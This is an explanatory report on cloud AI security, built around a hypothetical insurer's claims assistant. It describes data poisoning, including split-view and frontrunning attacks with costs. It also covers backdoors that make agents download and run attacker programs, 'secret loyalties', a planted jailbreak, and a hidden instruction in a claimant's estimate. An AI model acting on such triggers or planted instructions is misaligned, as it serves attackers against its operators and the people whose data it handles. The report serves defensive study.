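# Threats to AI Models and Data in the Cloud: Manipulation, Tampering and Leakage

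## The parts of a cloud-hosted AI system and who controls them

A cloud-hosted AI system is an AI model, with its supporting data and software, running on someone else's computers. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, owns those computers and rents out processors, storage and ready-made services to many customers, called tenants, at once. Renting spares an organisation the cost of its own data centre, but it also gives people outside the organisation control over parts of the system. An attacker may manipulate the data the system learns from or reads, tamper with the model, or cause its secrets to leak, and in each case much depends on who controls the part under attack.

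A hypothetical insurer wants an assistant for its claims department. The assistant will read each new claim, look up the policy and draft a reply for a claims handler to check. The insurer starts with a general language model made by another company (the base model), adapts it to its own records and runs the result in a rented cloud. The services described below are real.

Training produces a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. Software shows the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts the weights so that later guesses improve. Fine-tuning continues this adjustment from finished weights on a smaller and narrower set of examples, which here are old claims and the replies that experienced handlers wrote to them. Inference is the use of the finished model, which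 takes in text and computes an answer piece by piece without changing its weights.

### From old claims to live answers

The insurer's training data consists of its past claims, including their letters, medical reports and decisions. The insurer keeps this data in a cloud storage container called a bucket and gives the training service permission to open it. According to AWS's *Model customization access and security*, the service needs permission to read the training data and write the output back. Some of the data may come from outside, such as a purchased table of repair prices. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and their foreign partners, explains that training data needs protection because a model learns its decision logic from it, so anyone who can change the data can change the logic.

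A training job is the training run itself, with the machines, code and settings it needs. Data scientists commonly launch one from a notebook, an interactive page for writing and running code, according to Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, written for IBM's security-testing team. The machines are temporary. In the service described in AWS's *SageMaker AI Training Jobs*, the customer picks the type of machine and AWS releases the machines when the job ends. Anyone who later investigates the run therefore depends on the records it left.

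The job outputs the new weights as files, and where they are stored depends on the service. SageMaker, AWS's general service for building models, can save them to a bucket that the customer names. With Bedrock, its service for using and adapting other companies' models, AWS keeps the fine-tuned model in its own storage. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes two ways of encrypting it. By default, AWS uses keys that the insurer can neither view nor audit. Alternatively, the insurer can manage the key, follow each use of it in an activity log, and withdraw it, after which Bedrock can no longer decrypt the model. Bedrock has to use the key to work with the model, so managing the key gives the insurer control over the stored file but does not hide the weights from the platform that runs them.

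The weights also retain some information from the training data. Bedrock does not keep the training records after the job finishes, but AWS warns that a fine-tuned model can repeat some of them in its answers. AWS therefore advises customers to filter out confidential material before training. An insurer that forgets to do so has to delete the model, clean the data and train again.

The model registry stores trained models, and approved versions go into service from there. AWS describes its own registry as a catalogue of models and their versions, with details such as training metrics and whether someone has approved each version. Deployment from the registry can also be automatic, in which case approving a new version may release it to the claims handlers.

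The serving machine loads the weights into memory and answers requests. On Bedrock this machine belongs to AWS, even when the model comes from another company. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each model maker's software runs in a separate account in each region, which AWS staff operate and the maker cannot enter. The maker therefore does not see the insurer's prompts or the answers, but AWS can still read a claim.

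Context data are what the model reads when it is used. For the claims assistant, they include the insurer's standing instructions, the handler's question, the claimant's documents and any passages a search program fetches from the policy files. They may also include notes stored from earlier conversations. Most of this material starts out in the insurer's own systems, but a hosted search index can hold a second copy. OpenAI keeps such indexes, as well as files uploaded for fine-tuning, until the customer deletes them.

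Caches and logs are easier to overlook because nobody at the insurer creates them deliberately. A cache saves the intermediate results of reading a prompt, so the model does not have to reprocess the same long instructions for every claim. OpenAI may store these results in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed them. Logs record requests and answers. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain both, for up to 30 days by default. It excludes most content from these logs only for customers it has approved for stricter settings.

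On Bedrock, the insurer's choice of model can determine whether such a record exists. AWS's *Data retention* lists three models from the developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which AWS must keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its staff review them. AWS does not pass them to Anthropic. It retains nothing when the insurer uses Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. If the insurer's account is set to forbid retention, Bedrock refuses requests to the Fable models unless the insurer has obtained an exemption. A claimant's medical details may therefore stay in AWS's records for up to 30 days because of a choice that seemed to be only about model quality.

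### Three ways of buying AI in the cloud

The simplest option is to buy access to a model through an interface (an API). The insurer's software sends text to the provider and receives text back, and the insurer never handles the weights. A managed platform, such as Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, adds a choice of models and tools for adapting them, while the provider still runs the machines. The third option is to rent processors. The insurer downloads a model's weights, installs the model on a rented machine and takes charge of everything above the hardware and the provider's control software.

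These routes are not equally open to new customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations without earlier fine-tuning jobs lost access to self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. An insurer starting now could call an OpenAI model and supply policy documents as context data, but it would have to use another provider to fine-tune a model on its claims data.

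The table shows who usually controls each asset, though this varies by contract and service. "Control" here means the power to change or configure an asset, not just to use it.

| Asset | Model through an interface | Managed platform | Rented processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider for the base model; insurer selects any data it uploads | Insurer for its own claims; model maker for the base model | Insurer for its own claims; model maker for the base model |
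| Training job | Provider | Insurer picks data and settings; provider runs the machines | Insurer |
| Weights | Provider | Provider often stores them; insurer may manage the key | Insurer |
| Model registry | Provider | Insurer approves its versions; provider runs the service | Insurer |
| Serving machine | Provider | Provider | Insurer runs the software; provider runs the hardware |
| Context data | Insurer selects them; provider may hold copies | Insurer, with the provider sharing control of hosted search | Insurer |
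| Caches | Provider, with some settings open to the insurer | Mostly provider | Insurer |
| Logs | Provider for abuse monitoring; insurer for its own application | Divided, depending on model and settings | Insurer for its application; provider for its infrastructure |

Industry documents usually sort cloud services under other names: software as a service, platform as a service and infrastructure as a service. These categories fit AI services only loosely. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project under the standards body OASIS, uses the software category only for finished applications such as ChatGPT. Microsoft counts its Azure OpenAI service, which developers reach through an interface, as a platform. The first two columns of the table can therefore fall under the same industry category, although the insurer controls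 rather different things in each.

### Who answers for what

Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS looks after security "of" the cloud, which covers buildings, hardware, networks and the virtualisation layer (the software that splits one physical computer among several tenants). The customer looks after security "in" the cloud, and what that includes depends on what the customer has rented.

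If the insurer rents a virtual machine, it must update the operating system, maintain its own applications and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. If it rents only storage for its claims records, AWS runs the operating system as well, but the insurer must still classify the data, choose among encryption options and decide who gets access. Both have some of the same duties at different levels. For instance, AWS patches its infrastructure, and the insurer patches whatever it has installed on top. AWS applies the same general division of responsibility to Bedrock.

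AI adds duties that this scheme did not need to cover, such as responsibility for a model's training data or for the documents it retrieves. Microsoft divides them into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. CoSAI uses five layers, with separate ones for the organisation's data and the model's maker, and aims to make exactly one party accountable for each component. As of May 2026, CoSAI had found no published AI-specific version of the scheme from AWS.

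One of CoSAI's worked cases closely matches the insurer's situation. A chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection, which is input text that the chatbot follows as an instruction although its operator did not intend it to. CoSAI holds the model's maker accountable for the base model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is responsible for the isolation between tenants that should limit the damage. The application's developer should have built input checks and kept the chatbot away from data it did not need, and the organisation that deployed it should have classified the data and prepared for incidents. An insurer that writes its own assistant fills both of the last two roles, so it remains responsible for which records the assistant can open, even though it rents the model.

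CoSAI's summary matrix labels every layer of a system on rented infrastructure both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", even though CoSAI defines the first label as full accountability for the customer and the second as full accountability for the provider. Its more detailed tables are clearer. They make the insurer responsible for the operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring, and the provider responsible for computing, storage and networking. The insurer can use these tables to work out whom to contact when something fails, but what that party owes it depends on law and their contract.

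Microsoft advises organisations to begin with finished products, because these leave the customer with the least to secure. That is sensible for a company with few specialists, but CoSAI lists limited visibility into the model's behaviour and training data among the risks of such products. An insurer that cannot inspect the weights or the serving machine has to rely on what the provider says about their condition.

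### What there is to protect, and from whom

Security specialists describe three properties that a system can lose. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, such as a claimant's medical report or the model weights the insurer paid to produce. Integrity means that nobody changes data or software without authorisation, so the assistant applies the policy as the insurer wrote it. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Leakage is a loss of confidentiality, while manipulating data or altering a model causes a loss of integrity. Such changes can also reduce availability if the insurer has to take the assistant offline to investigate.

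*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning systems spread over many machines and owners, separates external attackers from internal ones. For a rented system, dividing attackers further by the access each one starts with helps.

- A stranger who can publish on the web needs no account with anybody. Model makers collect text from the web, so a stranger's page may enter a base model's training data, and it may enter the context data of any assistant that searches online. A claimant who sends the insurer a doctored invoice has a similar opening.
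- A paying user can send prompts and study the answers. The survey by Dang and colleagues includes attackers who query a model in order to copy it, or to find out whether a particular record was in its training data.
- Another tenant runs programs on the same provider's equipment, sometimes on the same physical machine, with only the provider's isolation measures in between.
- A supplier provides data, a base model or software that the insurer installs willingly. The supplier may be dishonest, or may itself be the victim of an earlier attack. NSA, CISA and FBI point out that bad data can compromise one model and then every model built on it.
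- An insider already has legitimate rights, as a data scientist at the insurer or an engineer at the provider. Stolen passwords give an outsider the same reach. Each of Hawkins's attack scenarios depends on valid credentials, which intruders find on file shares, on internal wikis and in public code repositories.
- Someone who has entered the provider's systems may reach whatever the provider holds. On a managed platform that can include the weights, the serving machine, the caches and the logs, all of them outside the insurer's view.

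The last case depends on how far the insurer trusts its provider. Dang and colleagues distinguish a provider that customers can trust fully, one that follows the rules but may look at what passes through its machines, and one that an attacker has partly taken over. Encrypting the stored weights helps somewhat with all three. Protecting the weights while the serving machine uses them requires special hardware, which an insurer has reason to pay for only if it distrusts the provider or doubts its ability to keep intruders out.

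## Three kinds of harm: manipulated data, altered models, leaked material

On March 19, 2025, the security company Tenable (2025) announced its Cloud AI Risk Report, warning that common combinations of weaknesses leave AI data and models in the cloud open to "manipulation, data tampering and data leakage". The announcement does not define the three terms, and the first two overlap, since tampering with data is one way of manipulating it.

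Other versions of the list pair these terms differently. Tenable's blog post about the same research, *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?*, lists "data poisoning, model manipulation and data leakage". ITPro's *AI is putting your cloud workloads at risk* and the Daily Guardian's *Cloud AI Workloads Found Critically Vulnerable* both use "manipulation" for models and "tampering" for data. Using "manipulation" for data and "tampering" for models is clearer, because specialists who write about poisoned training data often speak of manipulating data.

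### Definitions by asset and route

Two questions sort most incidents. Which asset did someone change or disclose, and by what route?

- **Data manipulation** is a deceptive or unauthorised change to the data a model learns from or reads while answering. Aimed at training data, it is called poisoning.
- **Model tampering** is a change to a model's weights, accompanying files or serving settings by a route other than its training data. The accompanying files include the one that tells the software how to cut text into pieces. The serving settings include which version of the model a machine loads.
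- **Leakage** is the disclosure of training data, customer inputs, outputs or model weights to someone not entitled to them.

At the insurer, slipping invented claims into the training bucket is data manipulation, and overwriting the weights file is model tampering. It is leakage if an engineer at the provider reads claimants' letters in a log without permission.

The route matters most when an attack could be classed as either data manipulation or model tampering. An intruder who alters the code of a training job tampers with the model, because the weights come out wrong even though every training example is sound. An intruder who rewrites the assistant's standing instructions manipulates data, because those instructions are part of the context data, even if the insurer's engineers think of them as a setting.

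### Other ways of dividing the same attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), groups attacks by the attacker's goal. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system reliably. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fail at its purpose and produce what the attacker wants. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information. "Privacy" here includes the secrecy of a model's weights, which security specialists would normally call confidentiality. For generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

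Grouping attacks by goal helps an organisation judge the harm an attack could do. It is less useful for finding the cause, because one technique can serve several goals. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection, which reaches the model through a document or web page, under availability, integrity and privacy. An insurer that has suffered an integrity violation knows that its model's answers are wrong, but must still work out whether to search its claims data, its weights or its incoming mail. The taxonomy also records the attacker's capabilities, such as control over training data, the model or documents the model reads. These capabilities are close to what "route" means in the definitions above.

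A larger difference is that Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data, but leave attacks on the hosting platform to traditional security taxonomies. Their scheme therefore excludes a thief who copies weights from an unsecured storage bucket, although the insurer's loss is the same as if the thief had used a cleverer method. Supply chain attacks, which reach a system through a component that somebody else made, appear in the taxonomy's index but not in its diagrams. Cisco, two of whose employees helped write the taxonomy, explains that such attacks are not a violation specific to a model.

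*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint government guidance issued through New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC-NZ, organises its list by asset alone: data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services. This gives a buyer a good inventory, but a poisoned model and a swapped one would both appear under "models".

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) covers only secret or unauthorised changes to AI systems and divides attacks by effect. Sabotage makes a model worse, for instance less intelligent or more expensive to run. Developers can usually notice it by measuring performance. Subversion makes a model work for the attacker. Its mildest form is a political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the bad behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present. Banerjee and Aarne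 worry most about a "secret loyalty", in which a model schemes on someone's behalf across many situations without a trigger.

Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models were not yet capable of such scheming. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the same year, reports that researchers can already train secret loyalties into models with downloadable weights, and that auditors who can only question the model fail to detect them. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the paper's definition of secret loyalty is wider and covers any model whose outputs advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure, whether or not the model schemes.

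The table shows how the terms line up.

| Term used above | Goals in the NIST taxonomy | NIST names for typical attacks | Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manipulation (training data) | All four | Data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning | Sabotage or subversion |
| Data manipulation (context data) | All four | Evasion, prompt injection | Neither, since the model itself stays the same |
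| Model tampering | Mainly availability and integrity; misuse if the change removes safeguards | Model poisoning; break-ins to the platform are out of scope | Sabotage or subversion |
| Leakage | Privacy | Data extraction, membership inference, model extraction; theft through the platform is out of scope | A loss of confidentiality, outside their subject |

Some attacks in the taxonomy fit none of the three harms well. In an energy-latency attack, a user sends requests that take the model unusually long to process. This slows the service for everyone but doesn't change any asset or leak any secret. A jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get past a model's restrictions, fits only loosely. The user adds deceptive text to the context, but that text is the user's own prompt, and the damage comes from what the user does with the answer.

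### Hard cases

Suppose an intruder with a stolen password uploads poisoned examples to the insurer's fine-tuning service. Under the definitions above, this is data manipulation, because the intruder supplied bad examples and the provider's training job then adjusted the weights as designed. An investigator who examines only the job's code and settings will find nothing wrong with them. Vassilev and colleagues, however, count public fine-tuning services, along with openly available weights, as a form of "model control" because both let an attacker modify a model's parameters.

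Now suppose the intruder trains a bad model elsewhere and puts it in place of the insurer's approved file. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap. The attacker used poisoned data, but only on their own machine, and the insurer's claims data is still clean. The harm came from replacing the model, so this is model tampering. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums and signatures against it. A checksum, or hash, is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A signature is cryptographic proof of who vouched for that fingerprint.

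A dishonest supplier is harder to handle, because if the maker of the base model hides a backdoor in it before signing the file, the signature and fingerprint checks will both pass. This is data manipulation if the maker planted the backdoor through training examples, or model tampering if the maker edited the weights, but the insurer may be unable to tell which. It can still trace the fault to the supplier, which is enough to know whom to call and which other models to distrust.

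Some incidents belong in two categories. A backdoor might cause the claims assistant to reveal another claimant's medical details whenever a letter contains a certain phrase. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list backdoor poisoning under privacy as well as integrity. If the attacker planted the backdoor through training examples, the cause is data manipulation and the result is leakage. An incident report should record both, because the insurer has to remove the backdoor and tell the people whose records were leaked.

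Model extraction is the copying of a model through permitted queries. The user pays for every answer and is entitled to each one, but together the answers can be enough to build a working imitation of a confidential model. This is leakage in a loose sense, because the copier may gain the model's abilities without learning its weights. Extraction doesn't change the original model, so checking its files would not reveal the copying.

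The definition of data manipulation needs the word "deceptive" as well as "unauthorised" to cover planted text. A claimant is authorised to send the insurer a repair estimate. If the estimate contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to recommend full payment, the claimant has manipulated context data without breaking into anything. This can work because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The model's weights do not change, and the assistant will handle the next claim normally unless it has saved the planted text in its memory.

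Data can also become unreliable without an attacker. If repair prices rise by a third while the assistant still relies on old claims, its estimates will be too low. Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards* describes this as data drift, in which changes in data over time reduce performance or create new weaknesses. NSA, CISA and FBI treat drift separately from maliciously modified data. Drift is not data manipulation because nobody has deceived anyone or exceeded their authority, but an attacker who adds a few false prices each month could make manipulation look very much like drift.

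Leakage, unlike manipulation, does not have to be deliberate. A fine-tuned model that repeats a claimant's address to the wrong person has leaked it even if nobody was trying to obtain it. The definitions differ because a disclosure exposes people whatever its cause, whereas a definition of manipulation that included every outdated or mistaken record would cover most data.

### Why the route matters

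One could object to separating data manipulation from model tampering, because poisoned training data does its damage by changing the weights, so both end with a bad model. A claims handler who sees strange answers could not tell a poisoned model from a swapped one, and it might seem simpler to call both "a compromised model".

Attacks with the same result can require very different access. A stranger who poisons web pages needs no inside access but, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Data for the later stages of training is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes inside access. They note an exception where a developer trains on users' feedback, because attackers without such access can coax bad answers out of a model and then rate them highly. Swapping a model file requires permission to write to the location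 where it is stored, or a way around that permission. An insurer can reduce the risk of a swap by limiting who may write to its registry, but this does not protect against a poisoned web page that the base model's maker collected two years ago.

Manipulated data and altered models also require different checks. A fingerprint taken when the insurer approved a model will expose a later swap or edit, but not earlier poisoning, because the model was already poisoned when the fingerprint was taken. Banerjee and Aarne add that crude edits to weights are fairly easy to notice in other ways. Setting many weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise raises the model's errors well above those developers recorded during training.

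Fingerprints can also help with data, so the division is not exact. Publishers of large training sets often distribute a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to others. An attacker can buy an expired address on the list and put new content there. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the publisher can guard against this by supplying a hash of the original content for the downloader to check against what arrives. This check reveals changes made after the publisher computed the hash, but it does not detect a page that was malicious from the beginning or the claimant's doctored estimate.

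Repair also depends on the route of attack. If the model file was swapped, the insurer can restore the approved one, provided it kept a clean copy and has shut the intruder out. After poisoning, it must find the bad examples and train again from a model that was never trained on them. More training on good examples may not be enough; Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Planted text is the easiest to remove, since deleting the document and any stored notes about it may be enough, but leaked material cannot be recalled.

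The objection is still partly valid at the start of an investigation, when the insurer knows only that the answers are wrong. A customer who uses a model through an interface may never learn more than that, because the provider holds the evidence of how this happened.

### How one harm makes another easier

Attackers can combine these categories. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that help other attacks, whether one person carries out both or two people cooperate. It covers 28 papers in which poisoning a model during training affected a later attack on it, and 12 in which one attack on a finished model helped prepare another.

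Poisoning can make a model leak information about its training data. Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in that data, could reveal that a named person once made a claim. It works because models behave slightly differently on records they were trained on. Duddu and colleagues explain that well-chosen poison widens this difference, partly by adding unusual examples, which models tend to memorise more than typical ones. Poisoning can also help an attacker reconstruct training records. Someone who can add a few claims to the insurer's data and later query the assistant may therefore learn more than they could with either kind of access alone.

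One leak can also make another easier. Duddu and colleagues tested whether copying a model helps an attacker learn the make-up of its training data, such as the proportion of men in it. The attacker trains stand-in models on data of known composition to learn how composition affects behaviour. On a collection of celebrity photographs, an attack using independently trained stand-ins distinguished a 45% share from a 55% share with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Results varied widely between runs. When the stand-ins had learned from the target model's answers, accuracy rose to 98% or 99%. On a second collection of faces, it rose from 55% to more than 91%.

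Reconstructed training pictures brought smaller gains for membership inference. At a fixed low false-alarm rate, the share of true members that the attacker identified rose from 1.5% to 3.5% at best on one image collection and from 2.5% to 2.8% on another. The share fell back when reconstructions made up three quarters of the attacker's substituted data, perhaps because their small errors added up. The reconstruction step also assumed that the attacker could see inside the model, which an ordinary customer of a hosted service cannot do.

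Leakage can also make manipulation easier. Vassilev and colleagues write that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks. An attacker who knows a model's weights can work out privately which inputs will mislead it before approaching the real system.

Combining attacks does not always help the attacker. Duddu and colleagues predicted that poisoning would make a model harder to copy, and tested this on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes. With 25,000 queries, a copy of the clean model gave the same answer as the original on about 67% of test pictures. Poisoning 5% of the training data reduced this agreement to about 40%. On CIFAR-10, an easier collection with ten classes, agreement fell only from about 90% to 84%, and with 2,500 queries there was no clear drop.

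Part of this result comes from damage to the original model. Poisoning cut the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy from 62% to 34%. The copy was about as accurate as the poisoned model, so the thief got a reasonable copy of a model of little value. These were small image classifiers, and the figures may not carry over to large language models, but an attacker who wanted to both copy and poison one would do better to copy it first.

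## Manipulating the data a model learns from or reads

Poisoned training data has a lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, whereas text planted in the model's context has an effect only while that text remains in the context.

### How a poisoned example changes a model

During training, software expresses the model's errors on a small batch of examples as a single number, the loss. For each weight, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

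new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Nothing in this formula depends on who wrote an example or whether it is true.

Suppose an intruder adds 50 invented claims to the insurer's fine-tuning data. Each contains the same unusual phrase and ends with a reply recommending full payment. Each time the training software processes one of these claims, it adjusts the model's weights to make that reply slightly more likely after the phrase. Thousands of genuine claims also change the weights, but none contains the phrase, so they do little to weaken the association. Eventually the phrase alone may be enough to produce the recommendation. The insurer would probably miss this backdoor because its tests use ordinary claims.

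Poisoning can also work without a trigger. The invented claims might understate the cost of repairing one make of car, so that the model learns to underestimate it generally. Training on genuine claims for the same make counteracts this effect, so the invented claims have to outweigh the genuine ones.

### How poison reaches the training data

More people can manipulate a model's data through the public web than by any other route. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote.

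Most planted text never gets this far. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment under someone else's web page ends up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many model makers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in saved copies with their own text. The program that extracts a page's readable text kept 71.9% of these replacements, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for layout, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a page picked at random:

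0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Online advertisements did not work as a route, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisement's text has loaded.

Graf and colleagues did not post on real websites, so their estimate does not account for spam protection, which would block some comments. It is also based on one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Graf and colleagues suggest that model makers remove comments or filter them separately, and give less weight to pages where people can post without an account. This would prevent much of the manipulation through comments, but an attacker could still publish their own pages.

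In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured what it would cost an attacker to buy the expired web addresses on a dataset's list. They call this attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's publisher and a later downloader see different things at the same address. They found that in ten image datasets, $1,000 would buy control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the pictures. In two of the larger ones, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%. The buyer could change only the pictures, since the captions were part of the publisher's list. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their addresses had expired.

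Published hashes prevent this attack only if every downloader checks them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted such checks. However, the checks also reject harmless changes, such as an owner resizing a picture.

Wikipedia needs a different defence because its content is supposed to change. Its editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a training set. However, Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot program visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given page and edit the page just before. The false text would stay in the snapshot even after an editor removed it from the live site. They called this attack frontrunning poisoning.

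The NSA, CISA and FBI discuss both attacks in their 2025 guidance, citing an estimate that frontrunning could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. They recommend that publishers take snapshots in random order or hold back new edits until someone reviews them. Either measure makes a short-lived edit less likely to end up in a snapshot, although a reviewer can still miss a subtle one.

An ordinary crawl of the web has no editors to review it and no approved original to compare it with by hash. For such data, the guidance suggests accepting an item, such as a picture with its caption, only if it appears on many websites. This would stop someone who owns a single expired web address, but it would do less against someone who can post comments on thousands of sites. The guidance advises organisations not to use web-crawled data if they cannot check it properly.

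The insurer cannot apply any of these measures to its base model, which another company trained long ago. Under the guidance, buyers in this position should ask the maker to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. This certificate is useful, but it covers only the poisoned data that the maker found.

Attackers can also manipulate the insurer's own data through user feedback, if the insurer fine-tunes the model on replies that claimants rated as helpful. NSA, CISA and FBI advise organisations to protect user feedback as carefully as other training data, and to retest the model each time they add feedback. Accepting ratings only from claims handlers would prevent claimants from manipulating the data this way, but a dishonest handler still could.

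The most direct way to tamper with the data is through a storage bucket that too many people can write to, because an intruder can add examples without passing any web filter. Strict limits on who may write are the first defence. The guidance also recommends a database in which nobody can overwrite an entry. Each correction becomes a new entry, signed by the person who made it. The training job checks the database's certificate before starting and does not run if the check fails. An intruder without a signing key then cannot change the data unnoticed. If the intruder steals a key, the signatures show which entries to distrust.

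The guidance also recommends provenance records, which log where data came from and what happened to it along the way. If the insurer learns that one supplier's price table was false, it can use these records to find every training run that used the table. The records don't block any route by themselves.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models looked fairly safe, because they train on so much text that most attackers could not plant even 0.1% of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage is the right measure.

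The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

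Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

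The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The backdoor was about equally strong in the smallest model and the 13-billion-parameter model, even though the larger one was trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after similar numbers of poisoned documents.

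Together with the estimate by Graf and colleagues, this gives a rough idea of the work involved. At a 0.13% chance per page, getting 250 documents into a training set would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. The same figures imply that about 6,300 comments would have to appear on crawled pages. An automated campaign could reach either number if its comments survive moderation and the model's maker uses similar filters.

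Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that switched its output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Packing many of them into the same batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because learning the link between trigger and German takes a certain number of separate updates. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

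These results cast doubt on a recommendation from NSA, CISA and FBI to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The agencies limit this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 documents in a web-scale collection is surely such a case, and 20 times more clean text did not help. Training on clean data after the poisoned data seems more useful than mixing the two, though Souly and colleagues tested this only on the language switch.

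### More harmful behaviour and larger models

A model that writes gibberish is a nuisance, and its users would soon notice. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both with a much more dangerous behaviour. The backdoor was meant to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, download and run a program chosen by the attacker. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then put each model through three more stages of training on clean data to make it an agent.

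The backdoor survived all three stages. With a trigger that could occur naturally in the user's own request, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so an ordinary evaluation would not have raised suspicion.

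The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, while others stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose. With the natural trigger, the imitated conversations reached only 3.2% on the largest model, while the prose reached 92.7%. The prose is also harder for defenders to filter out, because it resembles thousands of genuine documents, whereas a filter can look for text laid out as a conversation.

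The number of poisoned documents was also far larger than 250, since a share of 0.1% came to about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, using the rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. The exact rates are unreliable, because that was a single training run and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents produced the command on only 0.8% of prompts. Still, a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many times. The work of Souly and colleagues does not show that 250 web pages can take over an agent. Hu and colleagues tested no fewer than 2,500 poisoned documents, and they did not test the natural trigger with small numbers of them.

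Later training may remove biased opinions more easily than backdoors. Graf and colleagues poisoned small models, of up to 1.3 billion parameters, with text favouring one company over a competitor. Before assistant training, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Afterwards, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones, whereas in the experiments by Hu and colleagues larger models kept more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that clean training data contains much that affects a general preference but almost nothing that affects the link to a particular trigger. This is a guess, because the two teams used very different models and training.

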